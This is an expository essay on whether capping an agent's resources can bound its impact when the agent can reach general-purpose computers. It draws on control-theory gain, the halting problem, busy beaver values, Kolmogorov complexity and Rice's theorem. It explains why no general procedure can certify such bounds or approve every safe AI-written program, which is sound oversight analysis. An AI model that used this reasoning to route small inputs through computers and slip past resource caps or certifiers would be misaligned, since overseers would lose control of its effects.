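# Whether small actions have bounded effects in a world that contains general-purpose computers

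## What an amplification bound is and why resource caps need one

An amplification bound is a finite number that limits how large an effect can be relative to the input that caused it. It matters wherever someone hopes to limit what an agent (a person, a firm, an AI system) can do to its surroundings by limiting what the agent can spend. The hope rests on an inequality:

impact ≤ γ × resources + β

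*Resources* is the amount the agent uses, in a stated unit such as joules, dollars or bits sent. *Impact* is the size of the resulting change, measured in its own unit and compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The amplification bound, γ (gamma), is the most impact that one unit of resources can ever produce. A second term, β (beta), covers any impact that occurs when the agent uses no resources. For example, people may change their plans merely because they hear that someone has switched the agent on.

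Suppose γ is 20, β is zero, and resource use and impact are both measured in joules. An agent with a budget of 100 kilojoules then cannot cause more than 2 megajoules of change, and an overseer who wants a ceiling of 1 megajoule can halve the budget. If γ is unknown, the overseer can still measure the agent's energy use and hold it to 100 kilojoules, but can conclude nothing about its impact, because any ceiling is compatible with some value of γ. If no such γ exists, the cap needs some other justification.

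General-purpose computers are a reason to doubt that γ exists, or that anyone can know its value. A short input can start any computation the computer can run, and that computation can control any machinery connected to the computer.

AI safety researchers have previously sought to limit an agent's effects whatever its goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. This approach depends on measuring R. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that proposed impact measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, largely because they require someone to observe the state of the environment.

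Resource caps appeal to regulators largely because resources are easier to count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Osogami thinks this is a poor proxy for agents that do much of their reasoning after training, and would instead limit how many actions an agent takes in a row on its own. In the simplest version of the proposal, a run of T actions counts as low-risk if experience has shown that runs of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. This is in effect an amplification bound, because going from T − 1 actions to T is safe only if one more action cannot add much risk. The proposal also relies on developers being able to recognise and exclude harmful single actions, a premise that looks weakest when the single action is to run a program.

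### Gain, and the units it comes in

Control engineers have worked with γ for decades and call it gain. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, trace the theory back to the electronic feedback amplifier that H.S. Black developed in 1927, and describe finite gain as "at most an amplification by a constant factor". The theory treats a system as anything that turns an input signal u into an output signal y. The sizes of these signals are written ‖u‖ and ‖y‖, and lecture notes from KTH (2010), the Swedish technical university, define the gain as the smallest number that ‖y‖/‖u‖ never exceeds for any input. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, gives the form with both constants, ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + β, and explains that β allows for systems whose output is not zero when the input is zero.

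A bound on the gain is hard to establish because it must hold over all inputs. If an engineer tries a million inputs and never sees a ratio above 20, they have learned only that the gain is at least as large as the largest ratio observed, while a cap needs an upper bound. For linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output, engineers can calculate the gain exactly. For systems in general, Schuster writes, they can find only an upper bound, by finding a function that satisfies a particular inequality. If they fail to find one, the question remains open. These bounds are useful partly because they can be combined. For example, the small-gain theorem guarantees that a feedback loop is stable when the gains of its two parts multiply to less than one.

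A resource cap could work with a weaker bound than a constant factor. Teel and colleagues also consider gain *functions*, which bound the size of the output by a function of the size of the input. If impact could grow as the square of resources but no faster, no finite γ would exist, but a known resource budget would still imply a known limit on impact. A thorough case against resource caps therefore has to rule out usable gain functions as well as constant factors.

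The value of a gain means nothing without units, so a claim that computers have "enormous gain" must specify them. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a command 800 bits long makes 10,000 computers run for an hour at 200 watts each, consuming 7.2 billion joules. If sending the command took a thousandth of a joule, the gain is 7.2 trillion joules per joule. It is also 9 million joules per bit, or 12.5 machines per bit. If the message cost one cent and the electricity 300 dollars, the gain is 30,000 dollars per dollar. All these figures are correct, and they are consistent with the conservation of energy because the extra joules come from the power grid, just as an amplifier draws on its own power supply.

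Whether a system has an amplification bound can depend on how its input is measured. *I/O Stability* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives the example of an integrator, a device whose output is the running total of its input, which has no finite gain under any of the standard measures of signal size. A bath filling from a tap works the same way. If the tap drips slowly for long enough, the ratio of the water in the bath to the rate of the drip exceeds any number. But if the input is measured as the total water that has left the tap, the gain is exactly one. Anyone who claims that an environment lacks a bound therefore needs to say what counts as the input, and over how long.

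The size of an effect also doesn't show whether anybody chose it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, which changes who wins. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many other trivial events could have swung the same vote. A steerable effect, by contrast, is a large effect whose character the sender of the small input can choose in advance.

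### Programs, universal machines and halting

The case against a bound draws on a few ideas from the theory of computation, most of which go back to Turing's *On computable numbers* (1936). A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes symbols one at a time. Turing showed how to write any such table as a string of letters and then as a whole number. One of his examples, a machine with four rules that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, becomes a number of 47 digits. A program is therefore also data that another machine can store, copy or take as input.

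Turing then described a universal machine, which can compute whatever any machine M would have computed if a description of M is written on its tape. One fixed device can therefore do the work of every such machine, which is why lecture slides from the University of Washington call it the basis for the modern stored-program computer. This is also why the engineer's notion of gain is hard to apply to computers. An amplifier's designer fixes its response to every signal before it leaves the factory, whereas a universal machine's designer fixes only how it reads instructions, and whoever supplies the input determines the rest of its behavior.

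Some questions about such machines have no general method of solution, and the standard example is the halting problem: given a program and an input, will the program eventually stop, or run for ever? Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof, which is short. Suppose someone has a procedure H that always answers correctly. Use it to build a new program q, which takes the text of any program p and does the following:

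1. It runs H to find out whether p halts when p receives its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, q stops at once.

Suppose q receives its own text as input. If q halts, H must have returned yes, which makes q loop. If q loops, H must have returned no, which makes q halt. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it depends on what each program does with its own description. Strachey (1965) reduced it to a routine of a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal*.

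Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the phrase "halting problem" nor this proof appears in Turing's paper, whose machines are supposed to run forever. Turing proved that no procedure can tell which machines keep producing digits forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since his framework contains everything the proof needs.

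A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every one of its infinitely many cases. Many individual programs are still easy to settle, and a programmer can often prove that a particular one stops. But Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem for one fixed universal machine, where only the input varies, is as hard as the problem for all machines together. Their point applies to an environment that contains a computer, because the hardware stays fixed while the inputs change.

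O'Connor (2023), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, explains that anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting. No amount of waiting confirms that a program runs for ever, because it might stop at the next step. A property is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually answers yes in every true case and never does so in a false one, though it may run for ever on the false ones. Halting is confirmable, but never halting is not, because if both were, running the two confirming procedures side by side until one answered yes would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

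For an idealised computer-controlled plant, an overseer can search for an input whose effect is more than 20 times its own size. The overseer simulates the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for a step each, then the first three, and so on. If such an input exists and its effect shows within a finite time, the search will find it. If none exists, the search goes on forever without proving that the gain is at most 20, so an overseer who wants that proof has to get it another way.

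### Four things "there is no bound" can mean

Someone who denies that a computer's surroundings have an amplification bound may mean that no finite bound exists, that one exists but no general procedure can certify it, that certification is possible but requires too many resources, or that the certified bound is too large to be useful. An answer to one of these claims may not answer the others. For instance, the finiteness of real machines is a good reply to a claim of literally infinite gain, but it doesn't address a finite gain of 10^264, which occurs in a real case discussed below.

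Mathematical models with no amplification bound are easy to find. The dripping tap has no finite gain if we measure both drip and bath by their peak values. Another example is self-attention, the operation that a transformer (the design behind today's language models) uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that self-attention in its usual form has no global Lipschitz bound. A Lipschitz bound K guarantees that two outputs differ by at most K times the difference between their inputs, so it is an amplification bound for changes in the input. When a system has no such bound, the remedy is to alter the system, as Newhouse and colleagues did by modifying self-attention before they began.

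Certification can fail even for systems with very simple parts. For example, a plant's state might be a short list of numbers, updated at every tick by one of two fixed matrices (tables of multipliers), with an outsider choosing which. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether there is a limit on how far an initial disturbance can grow whatever the outsider chooses. They also proved that no algorithm can compute the pair's joint spectral radius, which *Undecidable problems associated with variational quantum algorithms* (2025) describes as the maximal long-run growth rate of such products. Many pairs are still harmless. If each matrix shrinks every possible disturbance, growth is bounded and the proof takes one line. The corresponding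 result for programs is Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial question about what a program computes, but it also doesn't rule out proofs for particular programs. A designer who can choose the system may therefore be able to pick one with a provable bound.

Computing time is a separate obstacle. A trained neural network is finite, and for common designs a computer could in principle find its smallest Lipschitz bound, but Newhouse and colleagues cite several proofs that finding it exactly is computationally hard. In a network of units that are either on or off, the obvious exact method checks every pattern of on and off units, and 300 units allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Better algorithms, more computing power or a smaller network can help with this problem, but not with undecidability.

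When the exact bound is impractical to compute, researchers use a looser one. Newhouse and colleagues bounded each component of the network and then added or multiplied the results, which compounds the looseness. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. One with a certified bound below 10 predicted the next piece of text correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model with no certificate. To match the ordinary model, they had to relax the weight limits until the certified bound reached 10^264. That bound holds for every possible input, but it is too large to rule out any effect of practical concern. Yet on a sample of 393,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), the largest activation, or internal signal, was 160 in this network and 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from its worst case.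 That is probably right for text of that kind, but the sample cannot show how the network would respond to an input chosen to produce large activations.

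## The case that programmable environments have no finite bound

Newhouse and colleagues could at least certify a finite bound for their network. For an environment that contains a general-purpose computer, there may be no finite bound to certify. The argument has four premises:

1. Access: the agent's input can reach a computer.
2. Universality: the computer is a universal machine, so it can run any program that the input contains.
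3. Unlimited running: nothing limits the time or memory that a program may use.
4. Coupling: the computer's output drives whatever the overseer is measuring, and each further symbol of output adds at least some fixed amount of impact.

Suppose all four are true, and someone proposes a γ of one million units of impact per bit of input. An agent can refute this with a program that writes the symbol 1 two billion times and then stops. The instructions for counting and writing might take 1,000 bits. The number two billion has 31 binary digits, so writing each digit twice and adding a two-bit marker to show where the number ends takes another 64 bits. If each symbol adds one unit of impact, the program causes two billion units, but the proposed γ allows only 1.064 billion for an input of 1,064 bits. A larger γ also fails, because every two bits the agent adds will double the count. Output can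 grow exponentially with the length of the input, while γ × length + β grows linearly, so a long enough program exceeds the bound for any choice of γ and β. The same holds for inputs measured in joules or dollars if each bit takes a fixed amount of energy or money to send.

This weakness doesn't require universality. An office printer with a field for the number of copies has it too, since ten digits can request almost ten billion copies. But an overseer can still write down a gain function for the printer, because d digits never produce more than 10^d copies. Universality also rules out any usable gain function.

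Sending a program that writes 1s forever is a quick way to rule out finite bounds. The program has a fixed length, but its impact exceeds any given number if the overseer waits long enough. However, this adds little to the dripping tap example, and an overseer could reasonably ask for a bound that covers only programs that finish. The more interesting version of the argument is limited to those programs.

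Critics can reject any of the argument's four premises. Those who reply that real machines have finite memory and energy deny unlimited running, and those who hold that computation need not affect the physical world deny coupling. Engineers who want to build in a bound can make any of the premises false. Metering prevents unlimited running, and a command language too weak to express every program removes universality. Isolation removes access if the barrier is on the computer's input side, or coupling if it is on the output side. Someone who thinks that extreme amplification is rare can accept all four premises and instead question whether the worst case should decide how people use resource caps.

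### Programs that halt

Suppose the overseer counts only programs that halt, and proposes a gain function f, so that no input of up to n bits ever produces more than f(n) symbols of output. The function may grow as fast as the overseer likes, provided that some program can compute it. The agent then chooses a number n and sends a program that does the following:

1. It computes f(n).
2. It writes f(n) + 1 symbols.
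3. It stops.

The instructions for computing f and writing f(n) + 1 symbols take a fixed number of bits, whatever n is. Encoding n adds only about two bits for each of its binary digits. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and n is 1,100, the whole program has 1,024 bits. This input is shorter than 1,100 bits, but its output is longer than f(1,100), so f does not limit output length. If the instructions are longer, the agent picks a larger n. Even a function such as 2^(2^n) fails in this way. Since writing f(n) + 1 symbols takes at least that many steps, f does not limit running time either.

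The mathematician Tibor Radó gave this kind of growth its standard form in *On Non-Computable Functions* (1962). He wanted very simple examples of functions that no program can compute, and was not studying amplification. His examples use Turing machines whose tape holds only 0s and 1s. Each of a machine's n states has two rules, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. A rule either halts the machine or specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. The busy beaver function, BB(n), is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of 0s.

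In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson traces the two-state machine that runs longest before halting when started on a blank tape. In state A, it writes a 1 and switches to state B, moving right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1. In state B, it halts if it reads a 1. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and returns to state A. The machine leaves four 1s on the tape and halts on its sixth step, so BB(2) is 6.

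No program can compute BB, or even an upper bound on it. Aaronson proves this from the halting problem. Suppose a program could compute a number f(n) that is never less than BB(n). To find out whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape, anyone could run it for f(n) steps. A machine still running after that will never halt, because it has outlasted every n-state machine that does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. As Aaronson notes, the proof leaves open that a computable f might fall short of BB only at scattered values of n. A second proof rules this out with a machine that computes f(n) and then idles for f(n)² steps, much like the program above. It shows that BB(n) exceeds any computable f(n) at every n beyond some point.

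The worst case for halping programs of a given size is finite. There are only finitely many n-state machines, so BB(n) is finite for each n, and the same reasoning applies to programs up to any given length in bits. A gain function for halting programs therefore exists, but no procedure can compute it, or any upper bound on it, for every input length.

### Steps per bit

An overseer who fixes the length of the agent's messages in advance needs only one value of the function, and mathematicians have found that value for very short messages. To turn these values into gains, we need the number of bits it takes to specify a machine, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rule tables. A machine with n states has 2n rules, and each rule has 4(n + 1) possible forms: two symbols to write, two directions, and n + 1 destinations (the n states and a halt). That makes (4(n + 1))^(2n)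 possible tables, the count Lin and Rado used in *Computer Studies of Turing Machine Problems* when they settled the three-state case in 1965. A three-state machine takes exactly 24 bits, and Lin and Rado's computer stored each of the six rules in four bits.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the longest halting runs for machines with up to five states:

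| States | Possible tables | Bits to specify one | Longest halting run, in steps | Steps per bit | Most 1s left on the tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,736 | 14.3 | 6 | 0.42 | 4 |
| 3 | 16.8 million | 24.0 | 21 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 4 | 25.6 billion | 34.6 | 107 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 5 | 63.4 trillion | 45.8 | 47,176,870 | 1.03 million | 4,098 |

With two or three states, the longest-running machine that halts takes fewer steps than its description has bits. Going from four states to five adds about 11 bits to the description and multiplies the longest run by about 440,000. The exact encoding matters little. Aaronson counts fewer tables, because a rule that halts the machine doesn't have to write or move, but this only shortens the five-state description to about 44 bits.

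Counting 1s instead of steps gives a much smaller gain. If the overseer measures electricity, steps are the natural unit, and the best five-state machine runs for about a million steps per bit. If each 1 on the finished tape operates a switch, a five-state machine can operate at most 89 switches per bit. Both measures eventually outgrow every computable function, but at any particular size the gain depends heavily on what the computer's output is connected to.

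The five-state value took 35 years to prove. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps in 1989. To prove that this is the maximum, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will run for ever. An online collaboration called bbchallenge began working on this in 2022, and in spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, the proof leaves out machines that duplicate others, lists the remaining 181,385,789, and determines whether each one halts. Algorithms that recognise particular families of behavior dealt with nearly all of them, but 13 machines needed proofs of their own. One of the 13 settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. According to bbchallenge's *TMBR*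 (2026), the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing has accepted the paper. For someone who wants to cap an agent's resources, the result gives a bound only for messages of 46 bits, less than six characters of text, sent to one very simple device.

Nobody has a bound on how long a six-state Turing machine can run before halting, though such a machine takes only about 58 bits to specify. The longest known halting run, by a machine that mxdys found in June 2025, exceeds 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10) and 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens. The record exceeds a tower whose number of tens is the value of another tower, which itself contains 10↑↑8 tens. Such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary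 Math* (2025) explains. Dividing by 58 to get steps per bit makes no visible difference in arrow notation.

The true six-state value may be larger still. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge listed 1,303 unsolved six-state machines. One of them, Antihydra, runs for ever only if a conjecture about sequences of whole numbers is true, and that conjecture resembles the notoriously hard Collatz problem. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, but they may be wrong. They quote Allen Brady, who wrongly made the same prediction about five states in 1990, and AI tools have since helped with many of the remaining six-state machines.

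For larger machines, a bound may be impossible to prove, not just difficult. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches through every proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, and halts only if it finds a contradiction. If someone could prove from these axioms that BB(748) is at most some number k, they could check that the machine is still running after k steps, conclude that it never halts, and so prove from the axioms that the axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, unless the axioms are inconsistent. By the count used in the table, 748 states take about 17,000 bits, or roughly two kilobytes. The standard axioms therefore can't prove any specific upper bound on how long halting programs of that size run on this device.

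### Software that is already installed

These figures count the whole program as part of the sender's message. On a real computer the sender usually needs to send far less, because a short message can call software already on the machine. The theory of *Kolmogorov complexity* gives a way to work out the difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce x. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop generates them, while a million letters drawn at random almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the letters will reproduce them.

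The complexity of a text depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that, for every text x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Given the interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x, U outputs x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each published this result, the invariance theorem, in the 1960s. An overseer therefore can't restore a computable bound by choosing a different universal machine, since the switch changes the length of the shortest program for any x by at most a constant.

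The constant c can be very large, though. If U is a bare computer and V is the same computer with a gigabyte of software installed, c is about 8 billion bits. A result that takes 8 billion bits to request from U may take only 160 bits, or 20 characters, to request from V. The output is identical, but the effect per bit sent is 50 million times greater on V. Whoever installed the software supplied the other bits, and a cap on the agent's resources doesn't include them.

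How much a message can be shortened depends on what software is installed. A compiler translates a short text into much longer machine code. With a package registry, an online collection of programs that computers can download, the message only has to identify a package. If the registry holds four million packages, 22 bits are enough to pick one, however large the package is.

An AI model can write the program it needs after it receives a request. Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deciphered a German wartime message that had remained unsolved since it appeared online in 2005. The model first wrote software in Python and C++ to simulate the Enigma machine and the bombe, the device codebreakers used against it. A request for such work can be only slightly longer than the encrypted message.

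The invariance theorem limits what installed software can add. A message of n bits to the equipped machine V can achieve no more than the best message of n + c bits to the bare machine U. But when c is 8 billion, this limit doesn't help an overseer, because on Radó's machines no bound can be proved beyond about 17,000 bits.

An overseer who limits the length of a message limits how many different effects the sender can choose among, even if there is no usable limit on how large each effect is. There are 2^22 different messages of 22 bits, so messages of that length can call at most about four million different programs, whatever software the computer has installed. Installing software lets shorter messages request some programs, but most others still need messages as long as before. On any machine, fewer than one in a thousand texts of a given length have a description more than ten bits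 shorter than the text.

### Typical inputs and harmful ones

A single extreme input is enough to defeat a bound, so the argument doesn't show what a typical input does. Lin and Rado's results for three-state machines suggest that long runs are rare among programs that halt. After setting aside mirror images and other redundant cases, they had 82,944 machines. Of these, 26,073 halted within 21 steps, but only one lasted the full 21 and only two lasted 20. The other 56,871 never halt, and all but 40 of them either had no way to reach their halting rule or fell into a simple recurring pattern. On real hardware, such programs would do little except use electricity until someone stopped them.

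Machines this small are weak evidence about software on real networks, and records of actual incidents are a better guide. How often random programs behave a certain way also matters less when an agent chooses its messages for their effects.

A large effect need not be harmful. The longest-running five-state machine that halts takes 47 million steps and leaves 4,098 1s on a tape, which hurts nobody. Counting steps or joules doesn't distinguish a weather forecast from a program that erases a hospital's records, if both use the same amount. The sender of a record-breaking program also has little control over what it does, because the record depends on a particular table of rules, and a different table would usually run for a different time. To choose which large effect the program has, the sender needs more bits to specify it.

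## The case that no general procedure can certify a bound

An environment that runs any program it receives has no finite amplification bound, but many computers run only what their owners have installed, and some of these do have a bound. An overseer responsible for thousands of such systems might want a tool that checks whether a proposed bound holds, given a description of the environment, but no tool can do this correctly in every case.

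### A start button that encodes the halting problem

Fix a number G, say one million, and choose any machine M and any input w for it. An engineer can then design an environment whose only input is a one-bit start signal. When the signal arrives, the environment does the following:

1. It simulates M on w, one step at a time, and emits nothing.
2. If the simulation halts, it emits G + 1 units of effect and stops.

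If M halts on w, one bit of input causes G + 1 units, so the gain exceeds G. If M runs forever, the environment never emits anything and its gain is zero. The gain is therefore at most G exactly when M never halts on w. A program can turn M and w into a description of this environment, so anyone with the overseer's tool could decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

A tool that gives only rough answers would fail too. The engineer can make the environment emit a thousand times G instead of G + 1, and a tool that could distinguish a gain that large from zero would decide the halting problem.

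The construction assumes that the simulation itself doesn't count as an effect. If the overseer measures electricity, the processor draws power at every step, so the overseer can check the start button by running the environment until it stops or has used more than G joules. The difficulty returns if the environment accepts inputs of every length. Suppose that on an input of n bits it simulates M for only n steps, then runs a heater that uses more than G × n joules if M has halted. The simulation uses energy roughly in proportion to n, so if G is large enough to cover it, the gain is at most G joules per bit exactly when M never halts. Every run of this environment ends, yet no tool can decide whether the bound holds for every such environment. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same device to show that such questions remain undecidable even for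 programs that always stop.

The start button is an instance of Rice's theorem, which H.G. Rice proved in 1953. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program does and not on how its text is written. Let φ_e be the function that program e computes, which has no value for inputs on which e never stops. A property P is semantic if, for all programs e and f,

φ_e ≃ φ_f ⇒ (P(e) ⇔ P(f))

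A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, following the definition in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026). A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. According to Rice's theorem, as stated in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), the set {i : φ_i has Q} is undecidable for any non-trivial semantic property Q.

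"The output is never more than G times as long as the input" is a semantic property. A program that outputs nothing has it, and one that repeats its input G + 1 times lacks it. "The program has fewer than a thousand lines" is not semantic, and a tool can check it by counting the lines. Running time isn't semantic either, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, so the case of electricity needed a separate argument.

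The general proof works like the start-button example. Suppose a silent program, one that runs forever and never outputs anything, has the property in question. We can then choose any program q that lacks the property and build a new program that silently simulates M on w and, if M halts, behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when M never halts on w. If the silent program lacks the property, the same construction works with a q that has it.

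Pérez-Acle also concludes from this proof that whichever answer is true of the silent program, no procedure can confirm that answer in every case where it holds. A silent program respects every amplification bound, so an overseer can't confirm compliance in general. The overseer can still confirm violations by searching over inputs.

### Whether any bound exists

An overseer with no particular G in mind may ask whether an environment has any amplification bound. This question is harder, because no finite set of observations can answer it either way. A measured gain of one million is compatible with a bound of two million and also with no bound.

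Deciding whether an environment's gain is bounded is at least as hard as deciding whether a program lists only finitely many different numbers. Let L be a program that lists whole numbers one after another, possibly for ever. Build an environment that, on an input of n bits, runs L for n steps, counts the different numbers listed so far, k(n), and emits n × k(n) bits. Its gain on inputs of n bits is then k(n). As n grows, k(n) never falls, and it approaches the total number of different numbers that L will ever list. The gain therefore has a finite bound exactly when that total is finite. Allowing an additive constant β doesn't change this, because once k(n) exceeds γ, the excess n × (k(n) − γ) eventually passes any β.

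Suppose L simulates M on w without listing anything and, if M halts, starts listing 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. The list is then finite (in fact empty) exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could confirm every finite bound would confirm that M never halts, and no procedure can do that for every M. Now suppose instead that L lists the number t after simulating the t-th step of M, and stops if M halts. The list is then infinite exactly when M never halts, so no procedure can confirm every absence of a bound either.

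Logicians grade the difficulty of such questions by the form of the claim. "The gain is at most G" has the form "for every input, something checkable holds". "Some bound exists" has the same form with "there is a γ such that" in front, which makes it a Σ₂ claim. Whether a program's list is finite is a Σ₂-complete question, meaning a program can translate every other Σ₂ question into it, so it cannot be restated in a simpler form.

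Pérez-Acle proves a version of this using a program p that is supposed to answer every request 0, 1, 2 and so on. A second program runs p on each request in turn and publishes a single zero after each answer. If p fails to answer some request, the second program gets stuck there, having published finitely many zeros; otherwise it publishes zeros forever. Deciding whether the zeros run out is therefore equivalent to deciding whether p ever fails to answer, which Pérez-Acle shows to be Σ₂-complete.

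Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question could not determine, for every environment, whether the gain has a bound. An overseer could use the device to test whether the gain is at most 1, then at most 2, then at most 3, and would eventually find a bound if one exists. If none exists, the tests would never end, and Pérez-Acle's paper includes a proof that no other way of using the device can decide every case.

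In this construction, L can list at most n numbers in n steps, so it is clear from the design that the environment never emits more than n² units. An overseer who accepts a quadratic gain function doesn't need to know whether a constant bound exists. But checking a proposed gain function f is no easier in general than checking a constant, because the engineer can build a start button that emits f(1) + 1 units.

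### Rulebooks and the programs they miss

Pérez-Acle's November 2026 paper is about a gatekeeper who decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs to allow and another for programs to refuse. Each verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a checking program can verify in finite time. In Pérez-Acle's example, the forbidden action is opening a safe. The certificate that a program opens the safe can be the number of steps after which it does so, since the checker can run the program for that many steps and look. Pérez-Acle shows that such a rulebook can describe a set of programs if and only if membership of the set is confirmable.

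So one rulebook can cover every program that opens the safe, but none can cover every program that never does. Pérez-Acle considers two other requirements. For each, no rulebook covers every program that meets the requirement, and none covers every program that violates it. The first is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Two outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have stopped early may only be slow. The second is that every request must eventually get an answer. The table lists these results alongside the two questions about gain.

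| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| The gain is at most G | Yes | No |
| The published output does not depend on the secret | No | No |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| The gain has some finite bound | No | No |

A practical gatekeeper might not mind missing a few safe programs if they were all enormous or bizarre. Pérez-Acle's second result limits how far this hope can go. Take any rulebook for allowing programs that is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe one, and suppose that its checking program is n bits long. Now write a program q that does the following:

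1. It searches through all possible certificates for one that the rulebook would accept as evidence that q is safe.
2. If it finds one, it opens the safe.

The program q searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, then q would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never does this, so q searches forever and the safe stays shut. Thus q is safe, but the rulebook does not certify it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can be written to use their own text as data, so q can refer to itself. Since q consists of the n-bit checking program plus a fixed search routine, it is about n bits long. Pérez-Acle wrote out q for four simple certifiers, and the fixed part was about 940 characters each time. The same argument applies to amplification if q instead emits G + 1 units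 when it finds a certificate that its gain is at most G.

Someone who follows the argument knows that q is safe and can add it to the rulebook by hand. But the same argument then gives another safe program that the enlarged rulebook misses. This happens after any finite number of additions, so every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs.

It is fair to object that nobody needs q, which only searches for approval and misbehaves if it finds it. Pérez-Acle also gives an example closer to an ordinary program. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as open. Searches up to 4 × 10^18 have found no exception, so the program will pass any test of reasonable length, but certifying it requires a proof of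 the conjecture. A few lines of code can therefore be very hard to certify. If someone does prove the conjecture, the Goldbach program becomes certifiable straight away, but q still cannot be certified under the rules it was written against, which shows that a fixed set of rules always leaves something out.

All of this assumes that programs may run without limit. With a time limit, every question in the table becomes decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must sometimes run for about as long as the limit.

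### What undecidability leaves open

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the property "This agent stays within its refund limit", and concludes that no analysis of behavior can be sound, complete and certain to finish over arbitrary programs. That is correct, but a company with one refund agent doesn't have to analyse arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. If every refund has to pass through a counter that blocks any payment that would take the total above 500 dollars, a programmer can prove that the agent stays within the limit by checking that the counter works and can't be bypassed.

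The question about any single environment is always decidable in the technical sense, because either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability requires infinitely many cases, and an overseer can face them in two ways. Designers may submit environments of any kind for approval, as they would to a regulator. Or there may be only one environment, containing a universal machine, and the overseer has to judge each message that someone wants to send it. No procedure can sort every such message into those that will cause more than G units per bit and those that won't.

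The theorem is also compatible with progress on hard cases. After settling the five-state case, bbchallenge's members solved about 60% of the six-state problem in 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, and developed some new methods along the way. Undecidability implies that no fixed collection of methods will settle machines of every size, but we can't infer from it how many interesting machines a particular collection will leave unsettled.

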